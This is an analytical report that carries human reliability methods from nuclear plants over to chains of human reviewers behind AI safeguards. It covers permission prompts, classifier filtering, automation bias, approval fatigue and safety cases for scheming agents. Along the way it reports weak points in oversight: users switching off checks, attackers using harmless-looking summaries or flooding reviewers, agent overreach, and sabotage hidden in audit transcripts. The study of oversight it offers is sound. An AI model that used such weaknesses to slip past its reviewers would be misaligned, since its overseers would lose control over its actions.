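The first approach gives .00014, from the late stop. The cognitive probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 200, so the analysts also used the second approach. They considered whether all seven actions could fail because of missing information, inattention, a skipped step or a misread instruction. They judged these mechanisms inapplicable or negligible because several alarms and procedures would alert the crew. This left the default probability for working on the wrong problem, .0005.

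EPRI derived this default from its minimum joint probabilities. It started from .00001, its minimum for actions with low dependence, and raised it to .00005 because the uncertainty was large. It then multiplied the result by ten for short periods, when an emergency team wouldn't have time to help. Presley and colleagues had already said that the .00001 had no particular technical basis. The final number in the example therefore comes from a minimum joint probability, even though the analysts had identified a specific cause. Thornsbury and colleagues cite an event at the H. B. Robinson plant in which a crew dealing with a fire overlooked seal cooling. The event is evidence for the cause they describe, but not for how often it occurs.

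The shared event's probability of .0005 is higher than the late stop's cognitive error probability of .00014. This is possible because the method behind the smaller figure leaves out crews that are working on the wrong problem. Adding the shared event corrects this and raises the chance of failing the late stop from .00057 to about .00107. In the first approach, each action's own probability already includes the shared failure, so the analyst has to remove the overlap. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026) describes the individual event as covering only the independent part.

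Gunter and colleagues compare the .0005 with joint probabilities from THERP, which could range from .000465 to .017 depending on which actions are combined. The upper figure applies when an action with a .035 error probability comes first and dependence is high. For two such actions, CDFM gives about .0017, a tenth of THERP's result, if their own probabilities stay unchanged.

This estimate may be too low. The shared event represents a mistake that defeats all seven actions, but two actions can share a cause that doesn't affect the other five. The last three actions all have high error probabilities because the crew has only ten minutes. A slow response might well defeat all three and still leave time to stop the pumps. If the analyst put those three in their own group, the first approach would give .027, 54 times the value for all seven. The choice of group can therefore matter as much as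 the choice of a dependence level.

CDFM needs little new data, and a plant can use its written accounts to identify what to change in its training or procedures. Peer reviewers in spring 2026 found no fundamental flaw, but they issued 11 findings and asked for better documentation of the technical basis. Two utilities were testing the method that year.

### Bayesian networks: the first failure as evidence

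A Bayesian network can represent the shared conditions that IDHEAS-DEP mostly leaves out. It extends Easterling's averaging over conditions to several interacting factors. The analyst draws links from factors such as stress to the errors they influence, and supplies the probability of each error for every combination of those factors. After each failure or success, software updates the probabilities of the factors and recalculates those of later errors.

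Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this within Phoenix, an HRA method that breaks a human failure down into specific mistakes, such as misreading a procedure or operating the wrong component. In their example, a nuclear plant has lost all AC power, and three operators go to the steam relief valves and open them by hand to cool the reactor. They must follow the procedure correctly and then operate the right valves. Stress and team effectiveness influence both tasks.

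The analysts used a questionnaire to estimate the probability of high stress at .333 and of poor teamwork at .438. The network gives these probabilities of miscommunicating information while following the procedure.

| Teamwork | Normal stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|
| Good | .0002 | .0269 |
| Poor | .0088 | .0353 |

Weighting the four cells by how likely they are gives an overall error probability of .0128. Cheng and colleagues then assume that the operators communicate successfully, which is a sign of better conditions. This lowers the probability of poor teamwork to .430 and of high stress to .323. The probability of operating the wrong component falls by about 2%, from .000457 to .000447.

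Cheng and colleagues mistakenly divide by 1 in this calculation. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the prior probability of the observed success, which was .987. The correct figures are .436 and .327, so the reduction should be even smaller.

The example also leaves out the case that matters most for backups, in which one failure follows another. We can calculate part of it from the published table. If the operators miscommunicate, the probability of high stress rises from .333 to .79 and that of poor teamwork from .438 to .60. If they then face a second communication task with the same error probabilities, they fail it with probability .026, about twice the overall rate. The implied dependence weight is .014, less than a third of THERP's weight for low dependence.

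For the same two tasks, SPAR-H would give complete dependence and a conditional error probability of 1, because one crew performs both in the same place within a short time. SPAR-H uses facts about crew, time, place and cues as proxies for every cause the tasks might share. In this part of the Phoenix network, only stress and teamwork can make the second task depend on the first, and the error probability cannot exceed .0353, its value in the worst conditions. THERP would give .062 for low dependence.

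Stress and teamwork may create little dependence, with most of it coming from a misleading procedure or a mistaken belief. The analyst would then have to add those factors to the network, because leaving one out has the same effect as assuming that it creates no dependence. The table may also understate how much conditions matter. The calculation can't distinguish these explanations, but it lets a reviewer see which assumption to question, unlike a rating of "complete" on its own.

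The data needed grows quickly with the number of factors. An error that depends on two factors, each with two states, needs four probabilities, while one that depends on nine such factors needs 512. Analysts can simplify the network or estimate some of the probabilities from simulator records, as researchers at the University of Maryland have begun to do. Experts have to supply the rest. Analysts also use judgement to decide which factors to include and how likely each is to be in a bad state.

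### Stress that builds up and fades

The miscommunication example treats the first error only as evidence of existing conditions, but an error can also make conditions worse. Cheng and colleagues call this dynamic causal dependence, and represent it by giving a factor a new probability at the next point in time. If the first miscommunication also made high stress certain, the chance of a second would be .032 instead of .026. The increase is small because high stress was already likely given the first error.

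In Boring's dynamic approach, actions depend on one another because they share performance shaping factors, which change during an event. Stress may take time to affect performance and may persist after its cause has gone. One factor can also affect another, as when time pressure increases stress. The analyst would simulate the whole event, updating the factors and error probabilities as it progresses.

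Suppose an operator normally makes an error on 1 task in 100. A failure immediately makes errors five times as likely, and the extra risk then halves every ten minutes. The error probability is .05 just after the failure, .03 after ten minutes, .02 after twenty and almost back to .01 after seventy. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether two actions count as close in time, as they would when assigning a dependence level in SPAR-H.

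A simulation can also model how a failure affects tasks beyond the next one. If the operator succeeds at a second task ten minutes after the failure, the error probability on a third task immediately afterwards is still .03, whereas THERP would give a probability slightly below .01. If the operator fails the second task and the effects add up, the error probability on the third rises to .07.

The drawback is that the analyst needs to know how strongly a failure affects people and how quickly they recover. If the extra risk took thirty minutes to halve instead of ten, the error probability after seventy minutes would be .018 rather than .010. Without measurements, the analyst has to guess these values, and running the simulation thousands of times will give a precise result that still depends on those guesses.

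Existing experiments don't show whether stress or a misconception causes the dependence between errors. In the simulator study by Ulrich and colleagues, errors of commission recurred from trial to trial, which either growing stress or an uncorrected misconception could explain. Their planned experiments with deliberate errors could help to separate the two if they also varied the time before the next task, because stress should fade during a quiet interval, while a misconception should last until it is corrected.

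## Why human reviewers behind an AI safeguard fail together

Many AI products combine an automated safeguard with human review. The safeguard is often a classifier, a program that sorts actions or text into categories such as safe and dangerous. The review may be done by a single user or by a reviewer chain, in which two or more people check the same item in turn and any of them can stop it. Like operators in a control room, reviewers can share bad instructions, fatigue or a mistaken belief. They also share the safeguard, which affects what they look at and how carefully.

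### Permission prompts

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, where a wrong command can delete files or publish private data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a simple safeguard in which the company's agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file.

In August 2026 a classifier took over most of this work for new sessions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment, and lets the rest run. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the agent makes no progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

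Other companies also sort actions by risk, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives several examples. OpenAI's Operator agent asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation, or return control to a person who changes the action's settings or adds information. Returning control requires more than a yes or no, so it is closer to the hands-on checks that Swain and Guttmann treated as independent. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers.

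When the user is the only human reviewer, the chain is a classifier and one person. An organisation could build a longer chain by having several employees read the conversations that a classifier flags, or several managers approve the release of a new model. If the reviewers all rely on the same classifier's selection or the same written evaluation, they will all miss what it leaves out.

### What reaches the reviewers

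With filtered review, people see only the items the safeguard flags. Anything it misses goes through, no matter how many reviewers there are or how careful they are. The reviewers can release items the safeguard stopped by mistake, but they may also release items it was right to stop. With full review, people see every item and have a chance to catch what the safeguard misses, but they have to read far more harmless items. Claude Code's older prompts come close to full review, and its new default is filtered review.

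Anthropic's test of the change allows a comparison of the two. The company paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

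| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Under filtered review, the 116 commands that the classifier allowed would have run. If the testers had also reviewed every command, 110 would have run. Full review would therefore have stopped only six more commands, even though the testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands overall.

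The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They did not see the classifier's verdicts, so they cannot have been deferring to it. A more likely explanation is that some commands were hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. If all the commands were different, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 experiments. But Anthropic does not report how many distinct commands it used, and a few hard ones that were repeated could account for much of the difference. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects might do better.

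Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison has the same weakness as filtered review: it leaves out harmful sessions that the monitoring missed. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose the classifier may have had different tasks.

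### Two people for each biometric match

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires two human reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Under Article 14(5) (European Commission, *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026), an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

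The rule will take effect on 2 December 2027, under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

This is filtered review, since the two reviewers see only the matches the system proposes. The filter does little harm here, because the rule protects people against false matches, and both reviewers see every match before anyone acts on it. If the system fails to recognise someone, neither reviewer will find out.

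Separate verifications can still be dependent. Article 14(5) does not bar the second person from knowing what the first concluded. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Both will probably compare the same two photographs. A face-matching system proposes the faces it scores as most similar, so its false matches will tend to be people who really do look alike, and the same resemblance may mislead both reviewers.

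### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to follow its wrong advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events.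 Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84% correct responses to 89%, but it moved their mistakes to the events where the aid had failed. The students could see every gauge throughout, as in full review. If reviewers can see a safeguard's verdict, full review may work partly like filtered review, because people pay less attention to whatever the safeguard has passed.

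People may not notice this happening. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.23 of these on average, missing 15%, while those working after the robot found 3.30, missing 34%.

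Both groups searched for about the same time, uncovered about the same amount of each image, and reported working hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an organisation cannot tell from a reviewer's time on the page whether the review was careful. The evidence for the difference is moderate, because the published p-value of .029 appears to be one-sided and a two-sided test would give about .07.

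Results from studies of AI advice are more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is another reason to be cautious about results from paid testers, although experts can also become careless when approving hundreds of similar items.

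### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This comparison is also weak evidence about how carefully they read commands, because people can reject a plan when they prefer a different approach.

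The test with planted commands provides better evidence. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers may account for part of the drop. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time, and they may have been less careful from the start.

Fatigue can be a common cause of failure, like poor lighting in a control room. If two reviewers both reach a dangerous item at the end of a long queue, neither may be reading closely, even if they have never met. Assigning more reviewers to each item can make this worse, because each person then has more to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer 5 actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can be less safe, because the reviewer spends attention on routine actions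 and has less left for the dangerous one.

Some people respond by switching off approval prompts. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how risky it is to switch prompts off.

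Asking users for approval less often is not enough on its own. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules in advance for whether the agent could always take a type of action, could never take it, or had to ask first. These participants saw fewer prompts about overreach (actions beyond the task) than people using other designs, but they approved a larger share of those prompts. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the agent carried out.

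Most of the rules, 114 of 140, only postponed the decision by requiring the agent to ask. The prompts covered only the actions that participants had chosen to decide on later, which may partly explain the high approval rate. Even so, the result counts against assuming that a person who sees fewer prompts will read each one well. A long run of approvals is also not good evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

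### Knowing that someone else is checking

A second person helps less if each person relaxes because the other is there. This can happen without either influencing the other's judgement of a particular item, as with the nurses who detected fewer errors in pairs than alone.

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether crews of two show less automation bias than people working alone. The experiment, detailed in Skitka's report to NASA, compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, using the same flight simulation and unreliable aid. Across all conditions, the pairs and solo students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

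If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, the pair would have missed only about 10%. However, this was a limited test of how two full reviewers would perform, because only the pilot could respond to events and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems while helping to monitor the flight.

Later experiments in Berlin measured checking directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people supervise a simulated chemical plant. In one of their three tasks, they could verify an automated diagnosis by opening the raw data behind it. People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses fully checked 85. At least one partner in each pair checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked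 alone.

The partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. At their individual rate of 59%, two people checking independently would have covered about 83% of the diagnoses, and the pairs covered 87%. The pairs gained so little because both partners checked less than they would have alone. If each had checked at the solo rate of 78%, independent pairs would have covered 95%. An analyst who used a solo reviewer's error probability for each partner would overlook this drop in checking, even if they allowed correctly for dependence. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the results show how much people checked, not how often they missed failures.

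*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people who shared the monitoring, and expected only the team's performance to count, caught 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. The combined results of two partners were no better than those of one person.

### Shared information and convincing output

Even diligent reviewers can fail together if they all lack the same fact. Permission prompts often show a command without showing what it will do, and having more people read the same prompt doesn't supply the missing information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents in that study.

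Reviewers can also fail together when they rely on the same AI-written summary. If it leaves out the dangerous part of an action, they will all judge a harmless version. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind expects attackers to use harmless-looking summaries this way, and to flood reviewers with requests until they stop reading. These predictions do not indicate how often such attacks would get past two reviewers.

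A shared policy can also lead every reviewer to make the same mistake. In the study of user-written rules, three categories of action included some that the task required and some that went too far. A rule allowing any of these categories would let the harmful actions through, whoever applied it. But a well-chosen rule can also protect all reviewers from a mistake. In the same study, a ban on one type of access to private data would have blocked all the overreach of that type without blocking anything the task needed.

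*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that the well-written explanations language models add to their advice make it seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because they made the AI's output easy to verify. An explanation that sounds reasonable may persuade every reviewer if it doesn't point to something they can test, such as a line of code.

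### Rare problems and blind review

People searching for something rare often miss it. In breast screening, for example, only 3 to 5 cases in 1,000 involve cancer. Dangerous actions by an AI agent are probably rare too, and a safeguard that removes the obvious ones leaves even fewer for reviewers to find. But even if each reviewer misses many of these, different reviewers may miss different ones.

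In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. About one image in ten contained at least one E. In the first experiment, neither partner saw the other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs together found 71%.

Individually, the partners found 50% and 46% of the targets. If their misses had been independent, each pair would have found about 73%, so partners missed targets together only slightly more often than chance would predict. Several participants found each target, whereas some of Anthropic's dangerous commands seem to have been missed by everyone. The experiment does not measure how much rarity contributed to the misses, because it had no comparison group with common targets and put people under mild time pressure.

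In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets remained. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image over the whole session, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34% of the targets and first inspectors found 44%, but the difference was not significant. Together, the two inspectors found 67%, close to the result for blind pairs.

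These results give only weak support for hiding one reviewer's findings from the next. The test may also have made the partner's failure too easy to notice, because the partner suddenly marked nothing in 80 images. Second inspectors looked at slightly more of each image in that part of the session. Reviewers would get no such warning from a safeguard that misses an occasional item. Cymek also describes earlier experiments in which people checked the quality of chemical products while doing other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less, while blind checkers did not reduce their effort. Blind review may therefore matter most when reviewers are busy.

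The same idea applies to the safeguard's own verdict. Asking people to decide before they see an AI system's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. It also makes automation bias easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong AI output. Under filtered review, however, reviewers know the safeguard has flagged every item they see, so its verdict can stay hidden only if some unflagged items are mixed in.

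### Accountability and different information

In Cymek's 2018 experiments, the loss of effort disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance. Each person then monitored the automation about as well as someone working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals did. A reviewer chain could provide this feedback by recording each reviewer's decisions separately and telling them what they missed.

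Holding people accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But more careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that making pilots feel accountable would improve their performance.

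In Skitka's experiment with pairs and individuals, people who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. Telling people that they must verify the instructions and adding the word "Verify" to each one had no significant effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For biometric matches, the main danger is accepting a wrong suggestion, which is the kind of mistake this training reduced. It would probably help less when reviewers have to find what a safeguard has missed.

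Reviewers can benefit from different information even when more effort would not help. Working with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, Anthropic strengthened its classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This was a test of software, but a person also needs to know where code is going to judge whether sending it is safe, so a second reviewer who looks up the destination adds more than one who rereads the prompt.

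Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons among the real bags so that screeners see threats more often and get feedback. An organisation could likewise plant dangerous items in its reviewers' queues and count how many they catch. It would need to include items that its classifier misses. In Anthropic's test, people were nearly three times as likely to catch a command that the classifier blocked as one it allowed, so a test using only blocked commands would greatly overstate how good the reviewers are as a backup.

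## The five levels applied to a chain of AI reviewers

Suppose a chain of three people reviews an AI agent's actions, and each would miss 10% of the dangerous ones when working alone. If their errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets past all three is .1 × .1 × .1 = .001. If dependence is high, the second and third reviewers each miss 55% of what reaches them, and the chance is .1 × .55 × .55 = .030, thirty times as high.

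The next calculation adds an automated filter that misses 5% of dangerous actions. Under filtered review, where people see only what the filter flags, the total miss rate is .05 + .95 × (chance that all three reviewers miss). For full review, we assume for now that people can't overrule the filter's flags, so a dangerous action gets through only if the filter and all three reviewers miss it. The full-review column applies the same dependence level at every step, including the step from the filter to the first reviewer.

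| Dependence level | Three reviewers, no filter | Filtered review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | .001 | .051 | .00005 |
| Low | .0021 | .052 | .00015 |
| Moderate | .0052 | .055 | .0006 |
| High | .030 | .079 | .0083 |
| Complete | .10 | .145 | .05 |

Going from zero to complete dependence multiplies the miss rate by about 3 under filtered review and by 1,000 under full review. But the filter's own miss rate, .05, is the lowest possible under filtered review and the highest possible under full review. With high dependence, switching from filtered to full review cuts the miss rate from .079 to .0083. Making the reviewers independent while keeping filtered review would only cut it to .051. An analyst who argues carefully for a dependence level but doesn't check what the reviewers see may therefore overlook the more important factor.

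Filtered review releases harmless actions that the filter stopped by mistake, but it also lets through more dangerous actions than the filter would alone. Full review does so well here partly because the filter's decision is final, so nobody can release those harmless actions. If the reviewers see everything and can also overrule the filter, the filter no longer stops anything by itself, and the first column applies. The miss rate under high dependence is then .030, still lower than the .079 for filtered review. However, the reviewers have far more to read, and if that raises each person's miss rate from .10 to more than about .21, this kind of full review does worse than filtered review by attentive people.

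The filtered figures use a miss rate of .10 for reviewers of flagged actions. THERP's formula for a task that follows a success would lower the first reviewer's miss rate to .05 under high dependence, and the total to .064. This reduction is plausible if the actions that software flags as dangerous are also easier for people to recognise, as Anthropic's test with planted commands suggested.

Dependence also has a small benefit in this chain. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, three independent reviewers together stop 14%, but three reviewers with high dependence stop only 10%.

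### What AI safety cases assume about human review

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several AI safety cases and risk models from 2025 and 2026 give some credit to human review or to layers of safeguards. None of those discussed here uses THERP's levels.

Some papers start by treating the layers as independent. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of several automated detection layers, assuming they fail independently once an attack is under way. A human analyst with limited time then reviews the alerts, so this is filtered review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same product for layers of defence, but adds that it needs correcting where the layers do not fail independently.

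Others hold that the developer has to demonstrate independence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The case limits the probability of unacceptable harm over three months to 1 in 10,000. Within that limit, it allots 1 in 40,000 to scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues its own aims. Two people review every safety-relevant change. The reviewing engineer must not be the one who gave the agent its instructions, and reviewers first look at the change without seeing the agent's explanation of it.

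The argument for this code oversight has four parts: full coverage, independence, review of changes in combination, and a fast response. It holds only if no two parts share a failure mode. Barrett and colleagues record this condition as an open doubt of high severity but do not quantify it. None of the evidence exists yet either, because the case is meant to support a decision to keep investing in the controls, not to deploy the agent.

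Their case replaced an assumption inherited from a 2025 Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. Part of that argument was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system would need similar skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls this an intuitive analogy that lacks substantial evidence. One of its counterexamples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after one faulty software deployment got through its ordinary controls. The review also gives common-mode failures, automation bias and limited review capacity as reasons to doubt human oversight.

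Another approach is to compare an AI system with existing practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a government system that helps officials evaluate tenders. It compares review by an AI system and a person with review by two people, using an inconsistency rate of 2.8% against a limit of 5%. This may be a reasonable test of whether the new arrangement behaves like the old one, but it can't show that the second reviewer is a good backup, because a limit on disagreement favours reviewers who make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad items, they disagree about 18% of those items when their errors are independent, 9% under high dependence and none under complete dependence.

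Quantitative risk models address dependence more openly, though mostly between the steps of an accident scenario and not between reviewers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to estimate conditional probabilities for successive steps and to consider how one step affects the next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists modelling such dependence among the hurdles to quantifying AI risk, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) represents it with Bayesian networks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that having many checks on a decision provides little assurance by itself, because checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. It does not give a way to calculate how much assurance is lost.

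### The case for using the levels

THERP's intermediate levels would give estimates between the two cases people most often quote, independence and perfect correlation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability .1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases, and if they are perfectly correlated, once in 10. The intermediate levels give about 3 in a billion for low dependence, 2 in 10 million for moderate and 5 in 10,000 for high. Requiring assessors to record a level would make any assumption of independence explicit.

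The example also shows that choosing a dependence level above zero isn't always cautious enough. Nobody could justify a failure rate of 3 in a billion for ten safeguards from the same field of research, and an analyst in a nuclear plant would probably set a minimum for the combined failure rate.

Assigning a dependence level can also put a number on a recorded doubt. Suppose the two reviewers in the robot manufacturer's safety case had to meet the 1-in-40,000 target by themselves for a single dangerous change. If their errors were independent, each could miss 1 dangerous change in 200 and they would still meet the target. With low dependence and the same individual miss rate, both would miss the change about once in 3,650 cases, 11 times the target rate. To meet the target with low dependence, each would have to miss only about 1 in 2,000, which is hard to believe of anyone reading code.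 This calculation shows why the actual case also needs its automated checks and the physical limits built into the robots.

The calculation is also easy to audit. A regulator who disagrees with "low" can replace it with "high" and recalculate the result by hand, which isn't possible with a network containing hundreds of estimated probabilities. The regulator can easily see what the assessor assumed, but the two may still have no agreed way to decide which level is right.

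The strongest argument for the levels is that an assessor can try them all. Suppose an organisation will accept a miss rate of at most 1 in 100. The first table shows that filtered review fails this test at every level, so the choice of level doesn't affect the decision. Full review passes at every level except complete. The choice among the middle levels matters only for the three reviewers without a filter, which pass under moderate dependence and fail under high. The decision changes at a dependence weight of .24, so the assessor only needs to find out whether the second and third reviewers' weights are above or below that value.

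### Weights and guidelines from another industry

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights for nuclear plants but didn't derive them from the records of reactor crews, so their nuclear origin is a weaker objection to using them here than it sounds. Yang and Park point out that the handbook itself recommended revising the weights as data became available. A weight of .5 means the same thing for code reviewers as for operators. An AI assessor lacks evidence for choosing a particular weight, and nuclear analysts often lack it too.

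The guidelines for choosing a level are harder to transfer. Suppose three people review an action hours apart, and the first has a .1 chance of missing a problem. If each reviewer counts as a different crew, the SPAR-H table gives low dependence, and SPAR-H's rule for a series of checks raises the third reviewer's dependence to moderate. The chance that all three miss the problem is then .1 × .145 × .229 = .0033. Swain and Guttmann's rule for checkers gives high dependence for the second reviewer and no credit for the third, so the chance is .1 × .55 = .055. This is about 17 times the SPAR-H result, although both rules come from the same tradition.

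The implied weight of .49 in the simulation with pairs of nurses favours Swain and Guttmann's rule, although the confidence interval was wide. An AI assessor without their own data would do better to start from studies of people checking one another than from a table designed for operators' actions during an accident.

The basic miss rates may also be very different. In Anthropic's test, people missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Three independent reviewers with that miss rate would all miss 64% of them, and three with high dependence would all miss 74%. The organisation would therefore gain much more from better reviewers, or from giving them better information, than from making them more independent.

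A further difficulty is that THERP's weights depend on the order of the reviewers when their miss rates differ, as those of automated filters and people usually do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), for example, 25 people and several AI models looked for flaws that a researcher had planted in records of AI safety experiments. For the major flaws, the average miss rate was .748 for a person and .559 for Claude Fable 5.1, counting a partly correct diagnosis as half a miss. Combining one person's results with the model's gave a miss rate of .480.

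If the model goes first, the person misses .480/.559 = 86% of what the model missed, which implies a weight of .44. If the person goes first, the model misses .480/.748 = 64% of what the person missed, which implies a weight of .19. From the same results, an analyst would choose a level near high dependence in the first order and near moderate dependence in the second. An assessor of a mixed chain should therefore record the conditional miss rates as well as the level.

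### Reviewers after the second

THERP's formulas account only for the preceding reviewer, so they overrate the third one if every reviewer gets certain items wrong. The experiment with planted flaws allows a rough test of this. Three to six people audited each record, and Shenoy and colleagues calculated scores for groups of different sizes, crediting each group with its best diagnosis of each flaw. The next table converts their scores for major flaws into miss rates and compares them with three models. The two dependence models use a weight of .33, which makes them match the result for two auditors.

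| Number of auditors | Observed miss rate | Independence | THERP's rule | Samanta and Mitra's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .748 | .748 | .748 | .748 |
| 2 | .621 | .560 | .621 | .621 |
| 3 | .546 | .419 | .516 | .550 |

The auditors missed 83% of the major flaws that one colleague had missed and 88% of those that two had missed. THERP's rule keeps the figure at 83%, so it slightly overstates the third auditor's usefulness. Samanta and Mitra's rule, in which each further miss makes the next more likely, comes closer. However, there were only 17 major flaws, all planted by one person, and the difference of .03 between THERP's prediction and the result could easily be due to chance. The evidence against independence is stronger. Auditors missed 74% of their chances to find a flaw of any size, and 48% of the flaws escaped everyone. If each auditor had missed each flaw independently with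 a probability of 74%, only 16% to 40% would have escaped everyone, depending on the number of auditors.

These auditors' results don't isolate dependence between humans. Everyone who audited a record received the same two AI-written audits of it, which could have drawn them all towards the same suspicions. The auditors also differed in experience, and some flaws were harder to find than others.

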